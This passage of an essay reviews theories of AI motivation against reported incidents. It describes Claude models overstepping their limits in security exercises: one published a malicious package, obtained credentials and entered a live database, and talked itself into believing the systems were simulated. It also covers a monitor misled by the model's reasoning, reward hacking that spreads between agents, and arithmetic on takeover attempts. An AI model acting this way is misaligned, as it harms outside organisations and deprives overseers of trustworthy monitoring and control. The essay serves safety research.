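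Money-pump arguments are one reason to expect drives to merge, but Carlsmith doubts that the losses are large enough to matter. Charisma and energy seem to contribute much more to success than immunity to money pumps. He adds that an agent with a rule against lying can have consistent preferences at any one time, even though its choices don't fit one unchanging aim of minimising lies. It refuses to lie now even if that will lead it to tell five lies later.

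### Claude models that attacked real systems

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) offers a test of these theories. It covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security exercises. The models had to find a secret on a fictional company's machines. Anthropic told them in its prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The runs took 10 to 34 hours of active work.

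In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 read that someone at the fictional company regularly installed a software package that didn't exist yet. It decided to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public source of most Python software. To register an account, it looked for a phone number and for cryptocurrency to pay for one, and eventually found a disposable email service that worked. Fifteen outside machines installed the package. One of them leaked login details, which the model used to enter a security company's live database.

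Mythos 5 kept writing that the internet around it was simulated. When other copies of the model saw each piece of evidence separately, they classified 79% of it as coming from real systems, but the original model's reasoning had clearly reached that conclusion in only 1% of its actions. Researchers then replayed the run from the point where the model committed to its plan and added signs that the internet was real. This raised the share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before. Only an explicit statement that the machine was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package there, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated place to upload it instead.

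Anthropic found no concealment, no coordination with other agents and no goals beyond the exercise. This counts against a hidden, lasting goal, though the company was assessing its own models and has asked METR to investigate independently. The case also shows that power-seeking doesn't require such a goal, because Mythos 5 went after money, accounts and passwords for a task it had been given that day.

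Shard theory fits the effect of reminders well. A message telling the model to stay within the exercise stopped it in 90% of replays when the message came immediately before the next action, in 55% with one turn in between, and in 40% with three. A single goal that included respect for the limits of the exercise shouldn't weaken so quickly.

Different cues also affected different models. Claude Opus 4.7 knew that it was attacking a real company but assumed it had permission. More evidence that the company was real barely changed its behavior, but a notice forbidding access cut the share of replays in which it touched the company's systems from about 69% to 23%.

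Persona theory can explain some of this, since a player in a hacking game is supposed to be persistent. Mythos 5 also admitted possible harm more often when researchers told it its answer was private (27% of the time, compared with 13%), as an embarrassed person might. But the theory doesn't obviously predict that a reminder would lose half its effect within two turns.

When Mythos 5 admitted a possible risk and researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7%. It usually resolved the conflict between finishing the task and avoiding harm by deciding that there was nobody to harm, rather than by giving up the task. Reflection may therefore make a system more consistent without making it safer.

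Training also offers some evidence about methods. Anthropic built tasks that were impossible to complete legitimately and rewarded the model for giving up. It left these tasks out of the final version of Mythos 5, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy, and now considers leaving them out a mistake. A version trained with more tasks designed to teach such limits scored about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 (best) to 10, compared with about 4.1 for the final model.

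### Cheating that spreads between agents

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran an experiment very close to the faulty test example, using 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. The agents were told not to cheat, but every problem included a test that no correct program could pass.

When agents based on the model GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. When a shared record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work. The model's weights were the same throughout, so the difference came entirely from what the agents had read.

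An agent that wanted only to pass could react this way, because the record shows it that cheating works. Telling agents in one sentence that programs are accepted if they pass the visible tests was enough to make 30 of 68 agents working alone cheat. But agents also copied cheats that had earned nothing. When the record showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance, 68% still copied the cheat. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who saw them cheated. Vaid suggests that the record gives agents both permission and a working method, and the method remains useful after the permission is gone.

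The change didn't last beyond the conversation. After seeing a cheat accepted, agents that stayed in the same conversation cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that started with an empty record. Fresh agents given only the first agent's notes cheated 39% of the time. These results fit drives or characters activated by the context better than a stable goal.

Shard theory and persona theory are harder to tell apart. Under persona theory, seeing the cheat turned the agent into a dishonest character, so the agent should also become more willing to lie or steal in unrelated tasks. Under shard theory, seeing the cheat only triggered a drive to pass tests, so other behaviour should stay the same. Vaid tested only programming problems, so the results can't show which theory is right.

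Training matters as well as context. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But the ranking of models may depend on the set-up. In another 2026 study, cited by Vaid, an earlier Claude model copied cheats much more often than an OpenAI model did.

Something similar happened outside this experiment. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents proving theorems in Lean. One found that it could make a theorem trivially true by redefining its symbols. The system automatically added accepted proofs to a shared library, where other agents found the fake ones, and the group soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

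In an incident with OpenAI's agents, bad behaviour seems to have spread through a message board. But the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

### Is a bundle of heuristics safer?

If AI systems are bundles of drives, one might expect them to cause accidents rather than carry out long plots. Sohl-Dickstein drew this conclusion from his hot mess conjecture, and the finding that models' errors vary more when they reason for longer gives it some support. If a takeover plan has 20 steps and the agent has a 10% chance of dropping the plan at each step, it will finish only about 12% of the time. A harmful accident may need just one bad step, so people will see many accidents, and can learn from them, before they see a successful plot.

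This reasoning depends on how often the agent tries. If it makes 20 independent attempts and nobody notices the failures, there is a 93% chance that at least one will succeed. Accidents also add up. If an agent does serious damage once in a million tasks, and its copies complete ten million tasks a day, they will cause about ten such accidents a day.

Copies may not fail independently either. In Vaid's networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. One agent's inconsistent behaviour is reassuring if the others correct it, but much less so if they copy it. Warnings from honest agents kept cheating at 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% when those agents stayed silent.

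People are a more general counterexample. They have conflicting desires, break their resolutions and disagree with one another, but they have transformed the planet. The survival of gorillas now depends on human decisions. People did this by pursuing particular projects for long enough, and by building institutions that continued when individuals lost interest. Mythos 5 likewise stayed with one plan for most of a run of nearly 1,900 actions.

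Drives that worked well in one environment can also have quite different results in another. People evolved a desire for sex, which reliably led to children until contraception became available. An AI system's drive to complete tasks might similarly be harmless until the system gets access to money, tools or the open internet. A bundle of drives may also be harder to fix than a single goal, because correcting the system's behaviour in chat can leave its behaviour in programming unchanged.

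A system that is a bundle of heuristics is therefore less likely to carry out a long, secret plot. How much harm it could do depends less on whether it is such a bundle than on what its drives are, how persistent it is and what it has access to.

### Can strange motivations be safe?

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a tangle of drives would be catastrophic in a superintelligent system. With so many drives, at least one will probably be open-ended, meaning that the system could always satisfy it a little better with more resources. If a system has 50 drives and each has a 2% chance of being open-ended, there is a 64% chance that at least one is.

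Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic when he wrote his essay, accepts that AI motivations may be strange but argues that this isn't enough for disaster. He says the open-ended drive must also outweigh everything else the system cares about. He considers how much the system wants what power would bring, how much it dislikes the means of getting power, how bad failure would be, and how satisfied it would be without rebelling.

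Some invented numbers show how these interact. Suppose power is worth 10 to the system, a failed attempt costs it 5, using forbidden means costs 3 either way, and behaving well is worth 4. If *p* is the chance of success, it rebels only if

$$10p - 5(1-p) - 3 > 4$$

which requires *p* to be above 80%. If its dislike of forbidden means rises from 3 to 7, it never rebels, even if it is certain to succeed. Carlsmith thinks Yudkowsky and Soares assume that taking over would be almost free for the system, so that any open-ended desire would tip the balance. This may be true of a vastly superhuman system, but it needn't be true of the intermediate ones that people will build first.

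He also argues that some motivations can be slightly wrong without being dangerous. If a system tries to create the best possible future, a small error in its idea of "best" could ruin the result because the system searches for extremes, a problem similar to the optimizer's curse. A rule against dishonest actions works more like a filter, since the system only has to recognise and reject them. Its concept of honesty might differ from ours in odd cases and still rule out the lies that matter, just as an image classifier can recognise nearly all cats without seeing them as people do.

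The comparison with image classifiers leaves out the agent's incentive to misclassify. An agent that wants to finish its task gains a lot by deciding that a forbidden action is allowed, while a classifier gains nothing by calling a cat a dog. Mythos 5 could recognise real systems when it saw the evidence separately, but rarely did so when doing so would have meant stopping. Carlsmith anticipates that an agent's pursuit of results will push against its rules, and the incident suggests that this pressure can distort the agent's view of the facts as well as its interpretation of the rule.

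Developers can reduce this pressure by giving agents an acceptable way to stop. In one run, a research model's target machine shut down, and the model went on to attack an outside company. Anthropic replayed the run with instructions that allowed the model to end a broken task without penalty, and in every replay it did so within four turns of discovering the shutdown. Another option is to have a separate system judge whether an action is allowed, but one of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the monitor accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real. When researchers showed the monitor only the messages, actions and results, without the reasoning, it flagged about half.

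Carlsmith himself calls it extremely dangerous to rely on strange drives to restrain systems smarter than people. He hopes that less capable systems that follow instructions about as reliably as those of 2025 can help researchers learn to build AI whose motivations people understand.
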